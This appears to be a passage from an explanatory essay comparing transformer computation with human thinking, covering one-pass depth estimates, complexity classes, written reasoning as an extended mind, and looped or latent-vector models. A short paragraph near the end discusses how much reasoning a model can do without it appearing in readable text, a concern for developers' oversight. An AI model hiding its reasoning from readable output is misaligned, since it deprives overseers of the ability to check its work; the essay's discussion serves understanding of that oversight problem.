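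Models can also do in one pass what takes a person minutes. For example, GPT-5.5 solves tasks that take a person about three minutes with a 50% success rate, without written steps. A rough count suggests that greater depth isn't the reason. A neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so its response is comparable to one weighted sum in a transformer. A transformer layer computes about six such sums in succession, four in the attention block and two in the feed-forward block, so the 80-layer example takes about 480 steps. Neurons would need 2.4 seconds for that many steps, at five milliseconds each. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any current model that reasons in text had more than about five times this depth, which would take neurons 12 seconds.

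The count is crude, because neurons do more than add up inputs, and people spend part of their three minutes reading and writing. But the difference between 12 seconds and three minutes is large enough to suggest that models do more of the work in parallel, or recall results that people have to work out, rather than going through the same steps faster.

### People with paper and models with text

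People and transformers both need to write things down when a problem gets long, but for different reasons. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Someone who gets stuck partway can usually take another step but may have forgotten the numbers. A transformer needs writing because it runs out of layers before finishing the calculation, even though it still has access to the numbers.

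A person tracking a ball under five cups has to remember only its current position, so with patience they can follow a long list of moves without writing anything down. At one move per second, 1,000 moves take about 17 minutes. Having so little to remember doesn't help a transformer that has to answer in one pass, because a long enough list needs more layers than the transformer has, unless TC0 equals NC1.

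Complexity theory can compare transformers with an idealised person who never makes mistakes but can remember only a fixed amount. Given enough time, this person can recognise any regular language, which includes tracking the cups. If the problem stays in view and the person can keep track of a few places in it, they can solve every problem in L. A single pass of a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC0, which is contained in L. Real people make mistakes, and with an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a person would complete 1,000 moves without error only 37% of the time.

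A more philosophical objection is that we shouldn't separate a model from its text. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his acquaintance Inga remembers it. They argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind, as long as he always has it with him and trusts what he has written in it.

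They also discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, but imagining the same turn takes about a second. Players therefore turn shapes on the screen partly to find out where they fit. This replaces some of the thinking they would otherwise do in their heads, much as writing a token does part of a model's computation.

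A model's text meets Clark and Chalmers' conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook. The text is always available, and the model uses it in every pass without having to find the right page. Because written steps add so much to what a model can do, questions about what a system can solve should treat the model and its text as one unit. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison between a person and a model that writes 20,000 tokens should let the person use paper.

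The boundary between the model and its text still matters for oversight. Another person can read Otto's notebook but not Inga's memory, even if both belong to a mind. A developer who wants to know how much reasoning can happen without appearing in the text therefore has to measure what the model can do between readable tokens, whether or not the text counts as part of its thinking.

Hidden computation in looped models is more like silent human thought, because these models can repeatedly update a vector before they produce a token. But developers usually set a maximum number of loops, while a person can keep thinking for minutes.

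A model that feeds its final vector back as input, in place of a word, comes closer to human silent thought. It can take as many silent steps as its context allows, and each vector could in principle represent something like a partly rotated object. It would also have an advantage over a person doing mental arithmetic, because its cache would keep the results of every earlier step unchanged.
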